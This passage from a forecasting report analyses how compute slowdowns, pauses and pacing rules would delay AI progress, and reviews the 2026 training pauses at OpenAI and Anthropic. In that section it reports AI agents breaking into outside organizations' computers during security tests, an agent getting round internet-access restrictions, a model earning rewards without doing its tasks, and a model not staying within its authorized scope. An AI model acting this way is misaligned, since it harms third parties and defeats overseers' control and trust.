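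The nuclear forecasts illustrate the difference. In 1975, forecasters extrapolated from growth in a period of weaker opposition and looser rules. By 1987, their figures already reflected years of protests and strict rules, as well as weak demand.

Existing laws can also start to restrain a technology without anyone making a new decision. A legal ceiling has no effect while the technology is far below it, and a safety rule for products above a certain size has none until someone builds one that large. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when the technology will reach existing limits, as well as whether governments will pass new laws.

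## What slower compute growth or a pause would do to AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capability extrapolate the growth of the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Compute grew quickly over the same years, so a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow needs to know how much time horizon growth would slow with it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a rule that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. The rule is the same whether a government limits compute or developers run short of money.

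### Why the time horizon might follow compute

The derivation starts from two observations. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a fairly steady percentage rate.

The model then makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm needs half the compute to produce an equally capable system, effective compute doubles even though the developer has bought no new chips. In growth rates,

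g(horizon) = γ × [g(training compute) + g(algorithms)]

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If A is the quality of the algorithms and E the compute spent on experiments, the growth rate of A is proportional to

E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast. That happens when

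g(algorithms) = (λ/β) × g(experiment compute)

If algorithms improve faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than experiments do, and progress slows until the two grow at the same rate. With compute growing as fast as it has, this adjustment takes only months.

Finally, suppose developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

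g(horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

The two observations imply that γ has been constant, because otherwise steady growth in compute would not have produced steady growth in the time horizon. The coefficient on g(compute) is therefore constant, which gives the proportional rule.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together imply that the time horizon doubles about 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the trend METR measured. If compute only doubles every year, the time horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

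The rule implies that, in the long run, the time horizon would stop growing if compute did. It would keep growing for a while because developers could still use their existing compute for experiments. If compute had quadrupled every year and then froze, the same equations imply that the time horizon would grow by about half in the first year, instead of more than tripling, and by a further fifth to a third in the second. A law that stopped companies adding compute would therefore take a year or two to have its full effect, whereas a ban on training and experiments would stop progress immediately.

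### How well the evidence supports the rule

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that shared algorithms but differed in training compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

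If γ is constant, the points should lie on straight lines with the same slope when compute and the time horizon are both on logarithmic scales. A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, gave an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text. The ratio of text to model size therefore differed between models, and that ratio affects how efficiently training uses compute. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

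Some flattening remained, and a curve that allowed for it fitted better still, at 0.972. Two families are also a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive. A more important limitation for restraint is that each family kept its algorithms fixed, so the test covers only the effect of training compute on the time horizon. It provides no evidence that better algorithms depend on compute, and that dependence accounts for about half the effect of a slowdown in the model.

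Recent progress may also be a problem for the rule. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the time horizon as doubling every four to seven months. If compute growth did not speed up to match this faster pace, the ratio between the two growth rates has already changed, and a forecast based on the 2019–2025 ratio would overstate the effect of slower compute growth.

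### The delay implied by OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its historical rate, and that compute would grow after 2030 at the same rate as in the projection's final year. On these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

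If compute growth slows, the forecast date for AI systems to complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, at 50 per cent reliability, moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the milestone arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. This delay is longer because AI systems can complete only shorter tasks at the higher reliability, so more of their progress towards month-long tasks has to happen after compute growth slows.

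If returns to compute are falling, as the flattening suggests, the delays get longer. For week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability, the delay rises from two years to seven.

This slowdown came from OpenAI's plans for what it could afford to spend, not from deliberate restraint. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the dates are outdated, but the size of the delays still shows how sensitive a long forecast is to compute growth. In the model, a legal limit that produced the same path for compute would have the same effect.

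Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth even without deliberate restraint. Lead time is the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Developers could scale up quickly when they needed only a small amount of rented compute, but now they have to buy tens of thousands of chips. Investors are also likely to fund this expansion in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before funding the next. A law that only held compute growth to this slower rate would cause no further delay.

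### If AI systems do the research

The proportional rule assumes that compute, not research labour, limits how quickly algorithms improve. If AI systems could do more and more of the research, algorithms might keep improving quickly on existing compute. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model rules this out by assumption, and say the model would stop being accurate once such a process began.

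Their appendix tests a milder version by adding human researchers to the model. If OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so human hiring makes little difference. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, the appendix's equation implies that research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that quickly, but it might be able to add AI researchers at that rate.

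Those AI researchers would also need compute, so a limit on compute would restrict their number unless each needed less compute to run. The equation also assumes that extra labour can always replace some of the missing compute, but economists disagree about whether it can.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the most advanced systems, they are strong complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other.

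The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods that work on small models usually work on large ones, a skilled team can make progress with little compute, but if some work only at full scale, even a million skilled AI researchers would have to wait for more chips. The data on wages and research compute were too limited to settle this.

Two later papers examine whether AI research could accelerate with compute and human labour held fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find still better algorithms. The loop can sustain an acceleration only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

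They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that for AI progress to accelerate on its own, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The current figure is about 9 per cent, according to a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but that the feedback is getting stronger. Shortages of experiment compute, training compute, data or human judgement could weaken it again.

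Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from the amount of research they produce per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly for a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI systems learn to do more tasks but need as much compute for each as before, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more tasks. If they only need less compute per task, the tasks that still require people limit progress. The acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains in efficiency, but it occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

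Tadepalli considers only the compute used to run AI researchers. He leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which are the limits that matter most in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Because his result depends on setting aside their main assumption, the 49 per cent figure is not the probability that the proportional rule will fail.

The proportional rule is a reasonable first estimate for now, because the feedback appears too weak to sustain itself. The rule becomes less reliable for forecasts further ahead. The longest delays in the projection fall in the 2030s, when AI systems are more likely to be doing much of the research, so those estimates are less certain than the ones for the next few years.

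### A pause while compute keeps growing

A limit on compute reduces an input to progress, but during a pause on development compute may keep growing, and developers can use what they have accumulated when they resume. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out the effect for the same 18-month period as his leader-follower model. That period ends when AI surpasses human scientists.

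As in that model, compute doubles every six months and the laboratory normally spends half of it on research to make its systems more capable. If the laboratory stops this research for the first 12 months, it will then have four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the original total. If it resumes with a one-eighth share, it has the same research compute at each point as it would have had 12 months earlier without the pause, so it repeats the original path 12 months late. Gan calls this the replay identity.

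After a two-year pause, the laboratory would need one thirty-second of its compute to repeat the path. It could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers.

If the laboratory returns to its usual half share, it progresses faster than before. It has four times the original research compute, and in Gan's model this doubles its speed, because research speed rises with the square root of compute. To find the new finishing date, we need to add up the research the laboratory has missed. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so if the laboratory pauses at month z for d months, the period ends at month T, where

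2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^((z+d)/12) − 2^(z/12)

The last two terms represent the research that the pause prevented, which the laboratory has to do afterwards. For a 12-month pause at the start, they come to 1, and T is 23.2. Gan reports the resulting delay of 5.2 months. The other delays in the table come from applying his equations to pauses that begin later or that also stop compute from growing.

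| 12-month pause | Period ends at month | Delay, months |
|---|---|---|
| Begins at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Begins at month 6 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
| Begins at month 12 | 27.3 | 9.3 |
| Begins at month 15 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Begins at the start, compute frozen | 30.0 | 12.0 |

A later pause causes a longer delay because the laboratory would have done more research in those 12 months and has less time left to catch up. The delay is also longer if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled only once a year and the full-speed period still took 18 months, a pause at the start would delay the end by 7.6 months instead of 5.2.

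The delay also depends on the milestone. The first one after the pause arrives 12 months late, the halfway point on Gan's capability scale about six months late, and the end of the scale about five. The capability curve is flat for a year, then rises steeply towards the old trend but doesn't quite reach it by the end of the period.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply a similar recovery. Suppose developers stop training and experiments for a year while their compute keeps growing. When they restart, they can immediately train a model of the size the old trend predicted, and only their algorithms are a year behind. If we ignore training time, the time horizon is then about six months behind its old trend instead of twelve, and the gap continues to close. Although the two models rest on different assumptions, in both of them a developer could make up about half of the time lost to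 an early one-year pause fairly quickly.

The proportional rule and Gan's equations differ much more when compute growth slows. If compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, the proportional rule halves the growth of the time horizon. In Gan's equations, the period lasts 22.5 months instead of 18, an increase of only a quarter. Even with no compute growth, it ends after 31.7 months. This is partly because the period is short, so slower growth has little time to create a large gap in compute. It is also because compute affects only the speed of research in his model, so existing chips keep producing progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that more capable systems also need larger training runs, or better algorithms that substitute for larger runs.

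### The overhang objection and the replies to it

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would leave an overhang of unused compute, which would make progress faster when the pause ended. In their view, a pause would gain little time overall and would make the most dangerous stage more abrupt, leaving governments and safety researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrived.

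In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability scale takes 2.9 months at full speed, but only 2.1 months after a 12-month pause at the start. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fourfold increase in training compute almost doubles the time horizon even if algorithms don't improve, so the first new AI model after a year's pause could be much more capable than the last one before it.

A related objection, which Grace lists among the arguments she has heard for letting AI progress move fast, is that researchers may do their best safety work just before someone builds a dangerous system. On this view, an early pause wastes time on systems too simple to teach them much. But perhaps nobody would recognize the right moment to pause, and a government that plans to stop at the last minute could easily be too late.

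At least in these models, overhang shortens the delay from a pause but does not eliminate it. The laboratory in Gan's scenario finishes five months late because it still has to do the research it missed. That is less than the 12 months a simple forecast would add, but more than a quarter of the 18-month period. Grace criticizes the habit of treating any pause that can't last forever as though it gained no time.

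How much compute accumulates depends on what the pause covers. If companies may still sell their existing systems, they have the money and a reason to buy more chips, and an overhang is likely. If the pause also covers new data centres, or if investors lose interest, the overhang may be much smaller. A pause could also slow later progress in ways that Gan's model leaves out, for example if experienced researchers moved to other fields. But researchers might also spend the pause thinking of experiments to run when it ended, which would speed the recovery.

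Governments can also regulate how quickly research resumes after a pause. The replay identity implies that a limit on the share of compute used for research could hold a laboratory to its original pace. Rapid catch-up therefore depends on a second decision, about how quickly to resume. Companies would probably press for a larger share, since the spare compute would already be there, but a government that wanted to avoid rapid catch-up could plan for that decision before the pause began.

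Whether a faster restart is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes the risk of operating a powerful system, which builds up over time, from the risk of training a more powerful one, which depends on how far capability advances. He assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's example. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory would wait while its system was still fairly safe and then spend less time at each of the dangerous later levels. A pause that began after month 12.8 would increase the risk, because the laboratory would spend the year operating a much more dangerous system.

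This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress does not make each advance more dangerous. People who worry about overhang think it might, because developers would have less time to notice a problem before training the next system. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart could add risk if they are right, so his calculation does not refute their objection.

The case for a pause is much stronger if safety research works. Gan also considers a laboratory that moves its research compute to safety for the first 12 months and then follows its original path. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. However, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, and Gan calibrated it to another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Returning to the original path also prevents the rapid catch-up that critics fear, so the benefit does not come from the pause alone.

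### Four ways to pace the frontier

In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. About a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for domestic regulation on behalf of the AI Futures Project:

- **A temporary pause** on improving the most advanced systems, including those a company keeps private. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
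- **Compute floors**, which are minimum shares of compute for particular uses, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the results of that safety research, which would discourage them from using it to advance capabilities.
- **A lag on research models**, so that companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
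- **A risk limit**, such as a 1 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

They recommend starting with the simplest option and moving towards options that could work better but are harder to carry out. They would use either compute floors or a research lag, not both. They see the pause as a stopgap and don't say how long it should last.

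The options change a growth curve in different ways. The next table compares a 12-month pause with the delays calculated by putting the example settings for floors and the lag into Gan's equations. Neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project reports those calculated delays.

| Rule, applied from the start | Delay to the end of the 18-month period | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause | 5.2 months | Flat, then a partial recovery |
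| Floors of 70 and 25 per cent | 15.1 months | Slower at first, with a delay that levels off |
| Nine-month research lag | 7.6 months | Less steep, especially towards the end |
| Risk limit | Depends on safety research | Full speed, then held back by the limit |

Compute floors of 70 and 25 per cent leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, a tenth of the usual share in Gan's scenario. The laboratory initially works at slightly less than a third of its normal speed. But total compute keeps growing, so after about 20 months the laboratory has as much research compute as it had before the floors applied. The delay approaches 20 months over time but never exceeds it.

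Fixed floors therefore lower the growth rate only temporarily. They leave progress a fixed distance behind where it would otherwise have been, like the one-off cut in factory output in the earlier example of Wright's law. To keep slowing progress, a government would have to raise the floors as compute grew. Lifland and colleagues recommend measuring the capabilities of the most advanced systems, including private ones, and adjusting the floors accordingly.

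The research lag matters most when AI systems are improving quickly and doing much of the research. If a nine-month-old model is almost as useful to researchers as a new one, the rule barely slows their work. In Gan's scenario, AI research becomes ten times as fast over the period for the same compute, so the lag becomes a serious handicap. The lag also targets the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. Forecasters should expect it to have almost no effect if they think compute is the only important limit, but a large effect if they expect AI systems to take over research.

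Gan finds that late slowdowns, such as those from a risk limit or research lag, can lower the danger from the leader's own systems but raise the danger worldwide if a foreign rival is still racing. The worldwide danger can rise because the rival can catch up while both are developing very capable systems. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly over the period.

A risk limit allows more AI development as safety research improves. Gan tests a limit of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. A company developing AI at full speed exceeds this limit from month 13.1. It then has to slow down and move compute to safety research until the risk is low enough to continue.

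The length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan chose the limit so that, at his estimate of that productivity, the longest delay to any milestone would be 12 months. If safety research is half as productive, the longest delay is 25 months, assuming the risk from full-speed development stays at 75 per cent. If that risk rises because safety research is weaker, the delay is almost 33 months. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the risk stays at 75 per cent, the delay is 52 months.

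A forecaster can estimate the effect of a pause, a floor or a lag from the rule and the growth of compute. To estimate the effect of a risk limit, they must also forecast progress in safety research and how strictly the assessors will judge it. The same limit could delay a milestone by a year or by more than four, even if every company obeyed it.

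## Whether the AI companies' pauses of 2026 slowed progress

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each halted part of their training, though no law required it. Both acted after their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during security tests. Each company had a close rival that could benefit from any delay, so the pauses are a small test of whether companies can hold back while competing.

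### What the companies stopped

Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Developers call a set of tasks and its scoring system an environment.

OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training of Astra, its planned next flagship model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to improve the isolation of its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen the training that teaches models to respect restrictions. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger RL runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them, and restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI had traced the July incident to its own agents on 20 July,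 so this hold lasted at most 39 days. On 1 September some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

OpenAI paused only part of its development work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in mid-August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing while the largest runs stayed on hold. OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

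Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three times the company held back some of its work that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning (RL) environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system behind them. They found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. After the summer's incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software.

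The April freeze is a doubtful case of deliberate restraint. Anthropic stopped changing its environments, which is different from stopping training, and it also had a commercial reason to do so, because a model that learns to cheat its scoring system is a worse product. Around the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. These moves probably slowed its progress somewhat, although the company gives no estimate.

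In September OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause in the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. It set no date, so forecasters could not calculate the delay from the announcement.

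### Withheld models and the frontier

OpenAI also announced, on 7 August, that its Astra model would come later than planned. A White House official said the company had volunteered this information to the government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. OpenAI had not made its original schedule clear, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

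OpenAI then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the model is more capable than its predecessor, it has advanced the frontier even though the public has not seen it.

When OpenAI delays a release, it loses revenue and learns less about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Restrictions on using the model inside the company may slow progress more. An unreleased model can speed up research by writing code and running experiments, but only if the company lets it use tools.

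### How strong the temptation was

OpenAI's summer halt lasted longer than the one week Rodriguez thought was enough to give rivals an opening. But the company had strong self-interested reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into outside systems, and a second break-in under the same controls could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Much of the harm it was trying to prevent would have fallen on other people, as AI Impacts' criterion requires, but OpenAI would have borne some of it.

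OpenAI's restraint also put it at less of a competitive disadvantage because Anthropic, its close rival, was slowed by its own pause in higher-risk training. Neither company describes an agreement to stop together, and each decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that it withdrew that commitment in February, yet it paused some training a few months later. A company's written policy can be a poor guide to how it behaves after an accident, when the danger is obvious and the public is watching.

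Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing frontier AI development means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntary or mandatory, not imposing a delay of fixed length. According to the article, market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last.

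### The most that a few weeks could change

The largest plausible effect of a two-week halt is a loss of 2/52 of a year's progress, or about 4 per cent. This assumes that the developer makes no progress during the halt and never catches up. The table shows the same calculation for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which normally rises 15 points a year, and for a time horizon that normally doubles every four months, or grows eightfold in a year.

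| Complete stop | Share of year's progress lost | Index points lost | Growth in time horizon over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 8.0-fold |
| 2 weeks | 4% | 0.6 | 7.4-fold |
| 5½ weeks | 11% | 1.6 | 6.4-fold |
| 8 weeks | 15% | 2.3 | 5.8-fold |

The actual losses were probably much smaller. Both companies continued other work, and engineers who could not start a large run could still prepare for it. The companies may also recover some of the lost time, because compute keeps accumulating. In Gan's equations, a five-and-a-half-week pause at the start of the 18-month period delays its end by only about two weeks.

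A short halt could delay a company's work by longer than the halt itself if it broke up a team or made the company miss its turn on a new data centre. There is no sign that either happened in 2026, but a company would have little reason to publicize it.

Even the largest losses in the table would be difficult to detect. A complete two-week stop would lower the score by only 0.6 points, and two editions of Epoch's own tables differ by 0.4 points in the score they give to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On Anthropic's version of the index, which has recently risen by about 29 points a year, two unreleased models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models of the same date. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, calculates that this gap equals three weeks of progress and treats each pair as two versions of one underlying model. If so, a developer's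 choice of which version to test can change the score by as much as a three-week halt would.

### The public index before and after

AI capabilities were improving unusually fast before the summer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

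Epoch's index shows no slowdown after the pauses. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 had been about 14 points a year.

However, Astra's score is a poor measure of the pauses' effect. The large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so any delay would appear only in those versions' scores. GPT-6.1 Astra might have provided the first such score, but OpenAI shelved its release. A disappointing score from a later model would not prove that the pauses slowed progress either, because the cause might be a bad idea or a failed training run.

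The ideal comparison for OpenAI would be an otherwise identical company that did not pause, and none exists. Anthropic is the nearest equivalent, but it paused some of its own training in the same weeks. Other developers have different amounts of compute and release models on different schedules, and those differences would obscure a gap of two or three weeks.

### METR's view from inside Anthropic

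Better evidence requires access to unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR this access from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw internal benchmark scores and data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in the newsletter thezvi. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

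That year includes the April freeze and the summer pause, so the estimate already reflects any slowdown they caused. If together they stopped all progress for three weeks, the ratio would have been 2.0 without them instead of 1.9. Anthropic would have had to stop completely for about 11 weeks to lower the estimate from 1.9 to 1.5, the bottom of the interval. Restraint on the scale of 2026 is therefore far too small to detect with this measurement.

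Anthropic also kept finishing new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. The pause might have delayed them a little, but it did not stop the company from advancing.

Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models that were not yet public. Delayed releases can therefore make an acceleration look smaller than it is.

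### What caused the acceleration

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with great uncertainty, about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

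METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This counts against the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, under which the pace of progress should double only if compute growth doubles. The comparison is indirect, because METR measured benchmark scores rather than time horizons. But if AI assistance is replacing some of the extra compute the rule requires, a limit on compute would slow Anthropic by less than the rule predicts, and a limit on the use of AI in research would slow it by more.

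A developer that has doubled its pace gives up as much progress in a two-week pause as it used to give up in four weeks. As AI becomes more useful to researchers, a pause of the same length prevents more progress. That may make companies less willing to stop, but it also lets a government prevent a given amount of progress with a shorter halt.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

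The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the change at OpenAI, because the assistants were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later and got the same benefit.

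METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025. It also warns that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Later data could help separate the explanations, since a single gain from RL should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the line curve upwards. dprkay prefers a mixture of a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and growth 1.63 times as fast afterwards.

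The author and investor Ramez Naam doubts that higher scores have translated into better research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models were improving quickly on public tests. Research requires people to choose a problem, interpret messy results and notice when an approach has failed, all of which are hard to score. METR acknowledges a similar weakness in Anthropic's index, which may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers.

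Naam's evidence and METR's evidence cover different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be right. An AI assistant that can't carry out a research project may still save its users many hours of programming. Naam's reading counts more strongly against the idea that AI can already improve itself without people. It does not show that the pauses worked, because research performance could have been flat for other reasons.

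Measurement is likely to get harder. Two weeks after its Anthropic report, METR published evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### The calls for a longer slowdown

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted pacing across the industry, which no company could provide alone. Anthropic, some of whose senior leaders signed, says this needs governments and companies to coordinate, unlike pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. It describes its own pauses as pacing within the company. For the industry, it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Making it lawful is difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.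 Anthropic again supported coordinated pacing in its later analysis of the security incidents, saying that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". One year is 26 times as long as OpenAI's two-week halt. At the recent trend, the Epoch index rises about 15 points in a year, nearly the full gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a one-year delay would almost certainly show up in the public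 measures.

Amodei made this appeal while METR was recording Anthropic's doubled pace. The appeal and the pace are consistent if he believes that slowing down alone would only give a competitor the lead, but they also show that Anthropic's support for a slowdown is weak evidence of how fast it is moving. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it another reason to keep up with its rivals.

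OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's sales. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving the decision to each company, but it does not address Amodei's worry that competition will make companies decide too hastily.

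On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Those provisions do not limit how fast a company may develop its models. Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match, does not limit the pace of development either.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in a document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show Anthropic has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her conclusion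 depends on the baseline, because doubling an unusually slow rate would not meet a standard based on the fastest one. Anthropic has also withdrawn its general promise to pause, so crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead it to stop.

An industry-wide slowdown would need some way to check each company's pace, and Anthropic's redactions show why that is difficult. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what had caused the acceleration would risk showing other developers how to go faster. But competitors who can't see the evidence have to trust those who have seen it. Evaluators inside each company could report its pace without publishing its methods, much as METR did, but this would work only if rival companies and governments accepted their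 word.

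## How to include human choice in a forecast

A conditional forecast may be right about a technology and still mislead anyone who needs to know what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without restraint and a 20 per cent chance with it, and puts the chance of restraint at 40 per cent. The unconditional forecast weights each case by how likely it is:

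0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

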